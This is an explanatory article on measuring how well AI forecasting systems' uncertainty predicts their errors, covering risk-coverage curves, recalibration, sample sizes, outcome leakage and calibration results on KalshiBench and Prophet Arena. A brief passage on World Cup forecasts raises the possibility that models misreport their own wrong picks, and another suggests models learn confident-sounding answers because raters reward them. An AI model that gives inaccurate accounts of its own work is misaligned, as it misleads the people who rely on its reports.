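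A skill score requires estimates on the right scale, so a rating from 1 to 10, or the spread of several runs, must first be converted. Sicilia and colleagues use Platt scaling, which sets the log-odds of being correct to $\alpha Z + \beta$, where $Z$ is the raw signal, and fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on a small sample of resolved cases, often fewer than 100. The analyst has to fit them on questions that are not in the test.

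### The risk-coverage curve

The risk-coverage curve is the measure closest to a reviewer's decision about which forecasts to keep. The reviewer removes forecasts starting with the most uncertain, and plots the average error of those that remain against the share that rem, called the coverage. Studies of classifiers usually measure error by counting mistakes, but the definition in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) also works with other measures, including the Brier score.

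The last column of the table is the risk-coverage curve for the eight forecasts. The average error is 0.011 for the four most certain forecasts, 0.137 for the five most certain and 0.148 for all eight. The jump from 0.011 to 0.137 comes entirely from the failed 80% forecast. A reviewer who checked the four least certain forecasts would have caught it. If she had checked only three, she would have accepted it, and the average error of her accepted forecasts would have been twelve times as high.

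Analysts summarise the curve by the area under it, which here is the average of the eight values in the last column, 0.072. Removing forecasts in random order would give an expected area of 0.148, because the remaining forecasts would have, on average, the same error as the whole set. Perfect ordering, which sorts forecasts by their realised error after the questions resolve, would give 0.041. Ordering by predicted error therefore achieves about 71% of the possible improvement over random ordering.

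Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that the area under the risk-coverage curve puts too much weight on confident mistakes. The most certain forecast is included in the average error at every level of coverage, while the least certain is included only when the reviewer keeps every forecast. With eight forecasts, an error on the most certain one gets about 22 times as much weight as the same error on the least certain.

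Changing one of the eight forecasts could turn this good result into one much worse than random ordering. Suppose the system had given 97% instead of 80% to the event that did not happen. That forecast would be the most certain of the eight, with an error of 0.94. The area would rise from 0.072 to 0.339, compared with the 0.186 expected from random ordering.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing the total error of the kept forecasts by the number of all forecasts instead of the number kept. An error in first place then counts eight times as much as one in last place. With the 97% forecast, the new area would be 0.134, against 0.104 for random ordering, which makes it 28% worse than random instead of 82% worse.

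The choice between the two areas affects published rankings. Traub and colleagues compared 13 uncertainty signals on six sets of images, and switching from one area to the other changed the top three on five of the six. In one case, the better signal had looked worse because of a few confident mistakes on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

A reviewer who worries most about confident errors might want a measure that penalizes them heavily. Anyone who already knows how many forecasts she can check needs only the curve's value at that number, rather than the area under it.

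### Why perfect ordering is out of reach

Rabanser and Papernot describe the perfect ordering for right-or-wrong answers, which places every right answer before every wrong one. Accuracy then stays at 100% until coverage exceeds the share of right answers. Tomani and colleagues had a version of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, answer trivia questions, and 84.4% of its answers were correct. When they dropped the most uncertain quarter of answers, accuracy rose to 92.6%. Perfect ordering would have raised it to 100%, which a better uncertainty signal could in principle have achieved because every trivia question has a settled answer.

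Uncertainty cannot rank forecast errors perfectly, because the outcomes are partly chance. If 100 events each have a best available probability of 90%, about ten will not happen. A perfect ranking would mark those ten forecasts as the most uncertain, but no signal available beforehand can identify them. If one could, 90% would not have been the best available probability for each event.

We can calculate the size of this effect for a system that always states the best available probability, with forecasts spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Random ordering gives an area of 0.167, and perfect ordering gives 0.043. Sorting by predicted error, which is the best anyone could do in advance, gives 0.097. The ideal forecaster therefore achieves only 56% of the reduction in area between random and perfect ordering. The eight forecasts achieved 71%, which must be partly due to luck.

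Rabanser and Papernot split the shortfall from perfect ordering into several parts, including irreducible noise, the limits of the model and ranking errors. Of these, only the ranking errors come from the uncertainty signal.

A fairer comparison uses the stated probabilities. The analyst sorts forecasts by predicted error and averages the predicted errors of those she keeps, which gives the curve to expect from a calibrated system. For the four most certain forecasts in the example, the expected average error is 0.089 and the realised average is 0.011. This difference isn't surprising, because if the probabilities were calibrated and the questions independent, all four forecasts would favour the correct outcome about 65% of the time. But 0.011 would badly underestimate the error to expect from such forecasts in future.

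### Does a signal add anything to the probability?

A new uncertainty signal, such as the model's rating of its own confidence, may be only a noisy copy of the stated probability, even if the forecasts it flags have larger errors.

Suppose a set of calibrated forecasts has 50 at 50% and 50 at 95%, and a signal flags 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, chosen at random within each group. The expected squared error is 0.21 for the flagged forecasts and 0.09 for the others, but only because more of the flagged forecasts are at 50%. Among forecasts with the same probability, the flag is unrelated to error, so a reviewer who already had the probabilities would learn nothing from it.

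Any signal that tends to peak near 50% will look informative in this way. Spread across runs is one such signal, because the variance of several probabilities with mean $m$ cannot exceed $m(1-m)$. Probabilities from different runs can therefore vary much less when they average 3% than when they average 50%.

The stricter test is whether the signal predicts the error that remains after the analyst subtracts $p(1-p)$. For a forecast $p$ and an outcome $o$, the remainder is

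$$(p-o)^2 - p(1-p) = (o-p)(1-2p)$$

For a yes/no event forecast with probability $p$, the analyst can subtract $p(1-p)$ from the squared error. If the forecasts are calibrated, the difference averages zero at every probability. The analyst can therefore correlate it with the model's uncertainty signal to test whether the signal predicts error beyond what the probability already implies, or use a regression to predict squared error from both $p(1-p)$ and the signal. A simpler method is to compare the errors of forecasts flagged as uncertain with those of unflagged forecasts that have nearly the same probability.

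Suppose a system gives each of 200 events an 80% probability, and 160 of them happen. Every forecast has a predicted error of 0.16. Now suppose repeated runs disagreed on half of the events, and 70% of those happened, compared with 90% of the half where the runs agreed. The average error is 0.22 where the runs disagreed and 0.10 where they agreed, so disagreement helps rank the errors even though the probabilities are all the same.

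The builder could then use disagreement between runs to improve the forecasts. Changing 80% to 70% where runs disagreed and to 90% where they agreed would lower the average error from 0.16 to 0.15. Predicted errors would then match the average error in each half, and disagreement would give no information about error beyond the forecasts.

Rabanser and Papernot describe a general version of this result and attribute it to earlier work. If no additional model can predict a system's mistakes better than the system's own confidence does, that confidence must be calibrated within many subgroups of questions as well as overall. A signal that passes the stricter test is therefore also evidence that someone could improve the probabilities.

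If forecasts are overconfident, a signal could pass the test just by identifying extreme probabilities. To prevent this, the analyst should use other questions to estimate $q$, the frequency with which events happen at each stated probability $p$. She then subtracts $q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$, the expected squared error of an uncalibrated forecast, instead of $p(1-p)$.

The stricter test cannot show whether a signal identifies poor 50% forecasts, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens and its remainder is therefore always zero. A signal could correctly identify every 50% forecast that the system made without checking a public register, and its test result would be no better. To detect such forecasts, the analyst needs to compare the system with another forecaster on the same questions.

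### How many questions a test needs

Realised errors are very noisy. A calibrated 90% forecast has an average squared error of 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.24. With 100 independent forecasts of this kind, a 95% interval around the average would run from about 0.04 to 0.14.

Comparing the errors of two groups of forecasts can take hundreds of questions. If a signal divides a set of 90% forecasts into halves whose expected errors differ by 0.05, the difference is large enough to be useful to a reviewer. An analyst would need about 360 questions in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many questions.

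Few tournaments are large enough to test an uncertainty signal. Metaculus scored 297 questions in its spring 2026 bot tournament, and the Pros answered 99 of them. If all 99 had been yes-or-no questions with forecasts near 90%, a test that split them in half could reliably detect a difference between the halves only if it was at least about 0.13, which is more than the average error itself. On ForecastBench, Dominus counts 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters and 521 dataset questions. Tournaments of this size can still support a rough statement about average accuracy.

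Collecting a large enough sample also takes time. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that ForecastBench needs about 50 days of forecasts to estimate a model's average accuracy reliably.

### Questions that share an event

Counting forecasts can make a test look much larger than it is. In ForecastBench's original design, each dataset question had eight resolution dates, from a week to ten years ahead. Karger and colleagues also paired questions and asked for the probability of every yes-or-no combination. According to slides from ForecastBench (2025), each model made about 11,250 forecasts per question set from only 500 underlying questions.

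If the same surprise affects several forecasts, each adds less evidence than an independent forecast would. For $n$ forecasts in equal groups of $m$, where errors within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of independent forecasts is roughly $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$. For example, 2,000 forecasts in groups of eight with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 440 independent ones.

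A single event can affect questions that look unrelated. Paleka and colleagues describe a system that makes forecasts in September 2024 about American politics in the following year. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election, so if the system confidently assumes one winner, it will probably do very well or very badly on all of them. If it gives a 90% probability to each of forty such events, and they all happen or all fail to happen, its average squared error will be either 0.01 or 0.81, and the forty questions will provide no more evidence about its uncertainty than one would.

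To calculate confidence intervals, analysts should resample whole events, each with all the questions that depend on it. Paleka and colleagues also recommend testing over several separate periods with different starting dates, so that one election doesn't determine every result. Results also depend on how questions are weighted. Peng and colleagues weighted questions equally in the Brier score but subquestions equally in ECE, so questions with many parts had more influence on ECE.

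### Leaked and wrongly recorded outcomes

Researchers often backtest a system to avoid waiting for new outcomes. They ask it about events that have already resolved and try to restrict it to what was known beforehand. If the answer leaks, the system becomes both confident and right, which researchers could mistake for evidence that its uncertainty predicts error.

Suppose a system would give 70% to each of 100 events without seeing the answers, with an average error of 0.21. It accidentally finds the answers to 20 of them and changes those forecasts to 95% if the event happened and 5% if it didn't. Their error falls to 0.0025. A risk-coverage curve would then show almost no error in the most certain fifth of the forecasts. But on live questions the same system would give 70% every time, so its uncertainty couldn't be used to rank its errors.

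Leaks of later information can be hard to notice. Paleka and colleagues restricted a web search to January–September 2024 and found a page dated January that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Search engines also use later knowledge to rank old pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only after the pandemic began.

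A model's training data may also include events after its official cutoff. GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, but when researchers told it that the cutoff was November, it gave the date of a meeting held that month. They could not rule out a good guess, because newspapers had discussed the meeting beforehand. They suggest testing only on events after the model's release or, less strictly, on events at least a few months after the cutoff.

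The choice of questions can reveal their answers. If someone in 2025 grades a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the answer must be no, because she could not yet have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

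Wrongly recorded outcomes make uncertainty look like a worse predictor of error, because they add the most error to confident forecasts. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% when software resolves questions by searching the web. If 2% of outcomes are recorded the wrong way round, the average error of calibrated 99% forecasts rises from 0.01 to 0.03, while that of 50% forecasts doesn't change. Analysts should check the outcomes of the most confident misses by hand, along with a sample of the confident successes, since checking only the misses would bias the result in the system's favour.

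### Easy questions and long horizons

Almost any uncertainty signal looks good when tested on a mixture of easy and hard questions. Bastani and colleagues cite a ForecastBench question about whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. Any competent system will be very confident in its answer, and nobody would ask an analyst to check it.

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of being wrong on each of 50 easy questions and a 30% chance on each of 50 hard ones. An uncertainty signal that separates the two groups but can't rank errors within either has an AUC of 0.78. If the reviewer has already set the easy questions aside, the signal's AUC on the rest is 0.5. The analyst should therefore repeat the test on the kind of question that people would consider reviewing.

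The time left before a question resolves has a similar effect. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes a benchmark built on prediction markets, notes that an event may be highly uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before. It excludes forecasts made in the last three hours. If a test mixes horizons, a signal can succeed just by tracking the time left, which the reviewer already knows. A chart in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* handles this well by plotting the average Brier score of Metaculus community forecasts at each horizon alongside the score expected if the forecasts were calibrated. But it uses up to 101 forecasts per question, so the points are far from independent.

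A reference forecast is another way to allow for difficulty. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the Brier score of the crowd's median at the time of each forecast. ForecastBench uses a related adjustment, whose formula appears in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026):

$$\text{adjusted score}_i = \text{Brier}_i - \gamma_i + \bar\gamma$$

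Here $\gamma_i$ is the difficulty of question $i$ and $\bar\gamma$ is a reference average. On market questions, difficulty is the squared error of the market price. On dataset questions, ForecastBench estimates it using a statistical model with a separate effect on the score for each forecaster and each question. Adjusting for difficulty makes a bad score count for less on a question that everyone got wrong.

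Subtracting the market's score from the system's also brings the test closer to what a reviewer wants to know. Suppose the system gives an event 80%, the market gives it 70%, and 70% is the best available probability. The difference in scores is −0.05 if the event happens and 0.15 if it does not. The expected difference is $0.7 \times (-0.05) + 0.3 \times 0.15 = 0.01$, which equals the system's excess error, $(0.8-0.7)^2$. The standard deviation is 0.09 for the difference, compared with 0.27 for the system's score alone, because much of the luck affects both scores equally.

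Analysts should test an uncertainty signal against both the system's raw error and the difference between its error and that of a good reference forecast. A signal that predicts raw error may only be identifying questions that are difficult for everyone, whereas one that predicts the difference identifies questions where the reference forecast did better. This comparison also works for 50% forecasts. If the system gives 50% to the correct answer and a forecaster who checked the register gives it 99%, the difference in squared error is almost 0.25.

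The result depends on the quality of the reference. A market price isn't always the best available probability, and a system that copies the market will show no difference from it even when both are wrong. Bastani and colleagues warn that adjusted scores become less certain when forecasters have few questions in common. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters shared none, so their comparison depended entirely on other models that linked the two sets of questions.

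Since March 2026, ForecastBench has reported an adjusted Brier Index, calculated as 100 × (1 − √S), where S is the average adjusted Brier score. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* explains that the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the index because Brier scores are hard to interpret. Good Judgment notes that the index leaves the leaderboard's ranking the same. Analysts should take the square root only after averaging. For a single unadjusted forecast, the square root of the Brier score is the absolute distance from the outcome, and averaging those distances would reward a forecaster for saying 100% when she believed 70%.

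### Choosing the cut-off beforehand

In the eight-question example, an analyst who chose the cut-off after seeing the outcomes could keep four forecasts and report an average error of 0.011, whereas a cut-off one place lower would have given 0.137. The same problem arises when she tries many signals and reports the best. If she tests twenty useless and independent signals at the 5% level, at least one will appear to work 64% of the time.

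An evaluator should choose the signal, the cut-off and any recalibration on one set of questions and test them on a later set. Related questions should stay in the same set. Otherwise, a cut-off chosen on a question about who won an election could be tested on a question about who won the primaries. Traub and colleagues chose the settings of their uncertainty signals on separate data, compared the signals on 500 resamples of the test set, and corrected for the number of comparisons.

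A well-chosen cut-off can still stop working when the questions change. Rabanser and Papernot found that as images became less like the training images, dropping the uncertain ones no longer left only the easy ones. A new model or an unusual run of news could cause the same problem in a forecasting system. The analyst also has to decide in advance whether to set her cut-off as a level of predicted error or a share of the questions. If the next season's questions are harder, she will have more forecasts to check under a rule that covers every predicted error above 0.15. If she instead checks the least certain third, her workload will stay fixed but riskier forecasts will go unchecked.

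## Probabilities, confidence ratings and ranges that models state

The easiest uncertainty signals to obtain are numbers that the model writes in its answer. Every forecasting bot already produces a stated probability. A user can also ask the model to rate how reliable its forecast is, which gives a stated confidence. When the forecast is a quantity, such as the size of this year's silver shortage, the model can give a range that should contain the answer, say, 90% of the time.

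A probability and a confidence rating can differ widely. A forecaster should give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads and be completely confident in that figure, but should have little confidence in a 50% forecast about a company's accounts made without checking the register.

A stated probability should match how often such events happen, and it implies a predicted error of $p(1-p)$. A confidence rating would be most useful to a reviewer if it predicted excess error, the part that better work could remove. The width of a range should predict how far the outcome falls from the range's middle. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range is about 3.3 standard deviations wide, and that distance averages about a quarter of the width.

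### KalshiBench and an ambiguous prompt

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. The questions resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. The models saw each question and its resolution criteria, but no news or prices. Nel asked them to answer "yes" or "no", then give a number from 0 to 100 for their confidence that the answer was "yes", and told them to be calibrated.

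The test set is called KalshiBench. The table gives each model's expected calibration error (ECE), calculated with ten bins.

| Model | Correct answers | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 73.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 80.1% |
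| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 73.7% |

Nel concludes that GPT-5.2, which ran with extended reasoning, was the worst calibrated of the five models, and that more reasoning may make calibration worse. The poor result may instead come from how Nel interpreted the model's numbers. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once, so it seems to have reported its confidence in its answer rather than the probability of the event. "No, 90" would then mean a 10% chance of the event, but Nel scored it as a 90% chance. The model's numbers averaged 79.8 while 40.3% of the events happened, and the difference equals its expected calibration error of 0.395. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 show the same pattern to a lesser degree.

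The last column avoids most of this problem because it treats 10 and 90 alike, as 90% confidence in an answer. Average confidence exceeded the share of correct answers by 4 or 5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 12 for Kimi-K2, 15 for GPT-5.2 and 16 for Qwen3. These gaps could understate miscalibration, since overconfidence on some questions can offset underconfidence on others, but they are much smaller than the published calibration errors. GPT-5.2 was still badly overconfident in its most confident answers, as about 28% of those with a confidence above 90% were wrong.

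The same mix-up also weakens Nel's finding that only Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than always forecasting the base rate would. If a model's forecast is 10% and the analyst reads it as 90%, the Brier score is a poor measure of the model's forecasting.

### Did Claude's confidence rank its errors?

Claude Opus 4.5 mostly followed the prompt, so its numbers can reasonably be treated as probabilities. Its ECE of 0.120 overstates its miscalibration, because even a perfectly calibrated system would show about 0.06 by chance on 300 evenly spread forecasts. A reviewer would benefit more from knowing whether its confident forecasts had lower errors. Nel gives the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, which is enough to closely approximate the realised errors.

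| Stated probability | Forecasts | Predicted error | Average realised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% or 90–100% | 56 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 10–20% or 80–90% | 48 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 20–30% or 70–80% | 66 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 30–40% or 60–70% | 60 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 40–60% | 70 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Stated confidence is a weak guide to which forecasts have larger errors. The 104 forecasts in the top two rows have an average error of 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the other 196, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. A reviewer who accepted only the 56 most confident forecasts would have expected an average error of 0.05 but got 0.21, compared with 0.227 for all 300.

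Claude's confident forecasts were less accurate when they predicted that something would happen than when they predicted that it wouldn't. Claude gave 20 events a probability above 90%, averaging 94.6%, and 14 of them (70%) happened. It would have scored slightly better on these events by saying 50% each time. The 36 forecasts above 80% had an average error of 0.26, against 0.17 for the 68 forecasts below 20%. The samples are too small to establish the difference, but it suggests that a reviewer shouldn't treat 5% and 95% as equally safe just because $p(1-p)$ is the same.

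Claude was working from memory in these results. It gave 56 extreme probabilities about next month's events, though a model that cannot look anything up should give few.

### Calibration when the model sees news and prices

The results look much better on Prophet Arena, the benchmark behind *LLM-as-a-Prophet*. It also takes its questions from Kalshi, but every model receives the same summaries of recent news together with the current market prices. The prompt asks directly for the probability that each market will resolve to yes. The researchers evaluated 23 models and variants on 1,367 events that had resolved by October 11, 2025:

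| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.188 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.193 | 0.061 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.234 | 0.118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 0.165 |

Eighteen of the models had a calibration error below the market's, though hardly any beat its Brier score.

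The market may also be easy to beat on calibration. About 76% of the events concerned sport, and Moshrefi (2026), who analyzed 23 million trades in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found systematic errors in Kalshi's sports prices when they are read as probabilities. A model could look better calibrated than the market just by correcting for such errors.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* compares the calibration charts of o3 and DeepSeek-R1, the best and worst models by ECE, and finds them similar in the middle of the scale. In the top and bottom bins, o3 was almost always right and DeepSeek-R1 much less so. Extreme forecasts were common, so this difference had a large effect on the averages. o3's accuracy in those bins also means that its confident forecasts were safer than its less confident ones, as deferral requires.

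These figures make the models look better than they are, for two reasons. First, the models could copy the prices. Second, the 1,367 events contained 72,136 yes-or-no markets, or about 53 per event. A single event might have one market for each team that could win a championship. Most of those teams have almost no chance, so it is easy to give them all a low probability.

This evaluation and KalshiBench use questions from the same exchange in the same year, and test models from the same companies. But they differ in the information supplied, the wording of the request and the scoring, and any of these differences could change the ECE more than the choice between two good models does. A published calibration error therefore applies only to the set-up in which it was measured, and someone who runs the same model with other tools or another prompt needs to measure it again.

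### How the question is put

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* tested several ways to extract a probability from five of its models, on a subset of 100 events. The wording of the request made little difference. GPT-5's Brier score stayed between 0.159 and 0.165 with the standard prompt, a shorter one, a longer one and one that another model had rewritten. Averaging the answers to all four prompts gave a score of 0.160.

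Scores worsened considerably when the researchers asked GPT-5 ten times for a plain yes or no and used the share of "yes" answers as its probability. The Brier score rose from 0.165 to 0.239 and the ECE from 0.020 to 0.071. All five models had worse Brier scores with this method. The researchers point out that ten answers can express only multiples of 10%, but for a calibrated forecaster, rounding to the nearest tenth adds at most 0.0025 to the expected score. A more likely cause is that a model that gives an event a 70% chance will answer "yes" nearly every time, since "yes" is the better guess, which brings the share of "yes" answers close to 100%.

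The researchers also asked for the probability of "no" in a separate request and averaged the two results. If a model gives 70% to yes and 40% to no, the second answer implies 60% for yes, so the combined forecast is 65%. Averaging lowered the calibration error for four of the five models, including Claude Sonnet 4, whose error fell from 0.046 to 0.028. The researchers take this as evidence that models are overconfident towards "yes". With 100 events the improvements are hardly conclusive, but they are consistent with Claude's high forecasts on KalshiBench.

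### Has overconfidence shrunk?

In Prophet Arena, later models are usually slightly better calibrated than earlier ones from the same company. Among OpenAI's models, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.058 for GPT-4o to 0.053 for GPT-4.1 and about 0.04 for GPT-5, but o3, which came out before GPT-5, had a lower ECE of 0.030. Among Google's, ECE fell from 0.079 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.073 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.061 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

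*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, on forecasts about science. All six were overconfident on yes-or-no questions and questions that asked for a date. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were relatively well calibrated, but only on multiple-choice questions.

The models seem to have been almost unable to answer the yes-or-no questions in that study. GPT-5.4 was right on 63.5% of the original questions but only 39.7% of the altered versions. Its overall accuracy was 49.9%, about the same as random guessing, so any confidence above 50% was too high. The older GPT-4o was right on 19.0% of the originals and 76.6% of the altered versions. Both models tended to give the same answer regardless of the question. GPT-4o leaned towards "no", and GPT-5.4 leaned less strongly towards "yes".

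*ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models and found that newer models were not always better calibrated. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its chance of being right as its confidence. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally helped, which is further reason to doubt that reasoning harmed GPT-5.2 on KalshiBench. However, these questions have settled answers, so they test how well a model can tell whether its answers are correct rather than how well it estimates the probability of uncertain events.

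Models' overconfidence has probably shrunk when they are given good information, but much less when they rely on memory or face questions that nobody can answer well. The studies used different questions and prompts, so comparing their figures can't reliably show a trend. None of the studies covers the newest models.

Nel suggests that models are overconfident because human raters reward answers that sound confident, and models learn to sound that way during training. Work on ranges suggests that models may instead consider too narrow a set of outcomes. Neither study tests its explanation in a way that would rule out the other.

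### Platt scaling can change which forecasts look uncertain

A builder who has resolved questions can correct much of the overconfidence without knowing its cause. Platt scaling, which Sicilia and colleagues used to turn raw confidence signals into probabilities, can also correct the stated probabilities themselves. A probability $p$ has log-odds $L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and −2.2 at 10%. The corrected log-odds are

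$$L' = aL + b$$

and the analyst picks the $a$ and $b$ that give the best log score on the resolved questions. If $a$ is below 1, all forecasts move towards 50%, which is what an overconfident system needs. If $a$ is above 1, they move away from it. The constant $b$ shifts every forecast towards yes or towards no.

Stretching or shrinking alone, like temperature scaling, leaves the order of predicted errors as it was. A shift changes the order. Suppose that a system is too inclined to say yes, and the analyst corrects this by subtracting 0.847 from every forecast's log-odds, with $a$ equal to 1:

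| Stated probability | Predicted error | Corrected probability | Corrected predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 4.5% | 0.04 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 15.5% | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 30% | 0.21 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 79.4% | 0.16 |

After the correction, a reviewer should start with the forecast that the system put at 70%, instead of the 50% forecast she would have started with before. The 10% and 90% forecasts previously tied for the lowest predicted error, but the 90% forecast now has almost four times the predicted error of the 10% forecast.

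This matters for Claude's forecasts on KalshiBench. Fitting the formula to the ten bins gives $a$ as about 0.48 and $b$ as about −0.28. A stated 95% becomes 76%, a stated 50% becomes 43% and a stated 5% becomes 15%. A stated 64% becomes 50%, so those forecasts are now the most uncertain. The predicted error of a 95% forecast rises from 0.05 to 0.18, while that of a 5% forecast rises from 0.05 to only 0.13.

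The value of $a$ is clearly below 1, by nearly six standard errors. The shift is less certain, at a little over two standard errors from zero. Both estimates come from the same questions they correct, so neither has been tested on separate questions.

A builder should refit $a$ and $b$ when she changes the model. In the science study, GPT-4o leaned towards "no" and GPT-5.4 leaned towards "yes", so a shift that improved GPT-4o's forecasts would have made GPT-5.4's worse. If she has too few resolved questions to estimate a shift, the cautious choice is to set $b$ to zero. This will partly correct the size of the predicted errors without changing the order of the reviewer's list.

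Platt scaling has only two adjustable numbers, so it is stable when fitted to a few hundred questions but cannot correct irregular errors. If a system were overconfident only above 90%, the fitted curve would also adjust lower forecasts that did not need correction.

### Ratings of the model's own confidence

Recalibration treats all forecasts of 50% alike. A confidence rating could in principle separate them, because the model might rate one 9 out of 10 and another 2. If the rating reflected how much the model had been able to check, the reviewer would know which forecasts to work on.

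Most requests for confidence are too vague to settle what the rating means. If a model answers "yes" with 80% confidence, the rating may simply repeat the probability of the event, or it may describe how good the evidence is, whatever the probability. KalshiBench shows how much two readings of one sentence can differ.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* has some evidence that ratings contain information. In a variant of the test with ten yes-or-no answers, the researchers asked for a confidence score with each answer and gave confident answers more weight. They specified that low confidence in "yes" should mean indecision, not belief in "no". The weighting improved the Brier score for all five models, and GPT-5's fell from 0.239 to 0.181. But all five did better still when asked once for a probability, and GPT-5 then scored 0.165. The ratings therefore improved a poor method, but may have contained no information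 that the stated probability lacked.

Models can also predict whether they will succeed at a task, which is closer to confidence in their own work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a model to estimate its chance of resolving each of 100 open mathematical conjectures, then had it try. After an audit removed 13 of the questions, the model's average estimate was 61.7%, and it resolved 10.3% of those remaining. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the score of about 0.09 it would have received by estimating 10% every time.

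Despite this, the model stated a higher chance for a conjecture it resolved than for one it did not in about 71% of such pairs. Ratings that are far too high can still rank questions usefully, and recalibration could then correct their level. But the evidence for the ranking is weak, because the model resolved only about nine conjectures. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from just above 50% to about 90%. Also, unlike the result of an election, success at mathematics is partly under the model's control.

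Models' later judgements of their own forecasts are also hard to interpret. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches and reflect on their picks. The share of its wrong picks that a model called incorrect ranged from 36% to 86%. That range may reflect differences in honesty, but it may equally reflect differences in what the models take "incorrect" to mean. In eight matches, all four models picked the favourite and were wrong. Four of those favourites drew and then lost on penalties. A forecaster who had given such a team a 65% chance could reasonably say that she had made no mistake.

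FOReCAst, a benchmark that scores both forecasts and confidence, takes its reference confidence from human forecasters rather than from outcomes, so a model can match it and still be miscalibrated. If people gave 80% to events that happened 60% of the time, a model that matched them would be overconfident by 20 points. Agreement with a good crowd is still useful to know, since a crowd's probability is less noisy than a single outcome, but it isn't calibration in the sense used for KalshiBench.

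Users might get more useful ratings by asking how far the probability would be likely to move if the model had access to every relevant public record. For a calibrated forecaster, the expected reduction in Brier score from new information equals the variance of the revised probability. Suppose the forecast about the company's accounts is 50% and would be equally likely to become 2% or 98% once the model had the register. It would move by 0.48 either way, so the expected reduction is $0.48^2 = 0.23$, almost all of the original expected score of 0.25. For a coin toss, the expected movement should be zero. An analyst could check such ratings by having someone do the extra research on a sample of questions and comparing the ratings with how far the forecasts moved.

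### Ranges for numerical questions

On questions about quantities, a model can express its uncertainty as a range. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for a lower bound, a median and an upper bound on 1,000 questions they had generated from news articles. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. In the main test, the models could run unlimited searches of about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025.

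The simplest measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. If the model claims 90%, coverage should be close to 90%. But a model could reach any target by giving absurdly wide ranges, so Qin and Andriushchenko also use the interval score. For a range from $l$ to $u$, an outcome $y$ and a target of $1-\alpha$, it is

$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance by which } y \text{ falls outside the range})$$

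and lower is better. For a 90% range, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each unit of distance outside the range costs 20. One question in the benchmark asks for the silver supply deficit in 2025, which turned out to be 117.6 million ounces. A range of 100 to 150 would score 50, its width. A range of 120 to 140 is narrower but misses by 2.4, so it would score $20 + 20 \times 2.4 = 68$.

Because of the factor of 20, a forecaster does best by giving the 90% range she actually believes. Raising the upper bound by one unit always adds 1 to the penalty, and subtracts 20 if the outcome lies above the new bound. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of such an outcome is more than one in twenty. She should stop when she thinks there is a 5% chance of an outcome above the range and, by the same reasoning, a 5% chance of one below it.

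Quantities in millions of ounces can't sensibly be averaged with percentages, so the benchmark first takes logarithms of the bounds and the outcome. A range of 100 to 150 then has the same width as one of 1,000 to 1,500.

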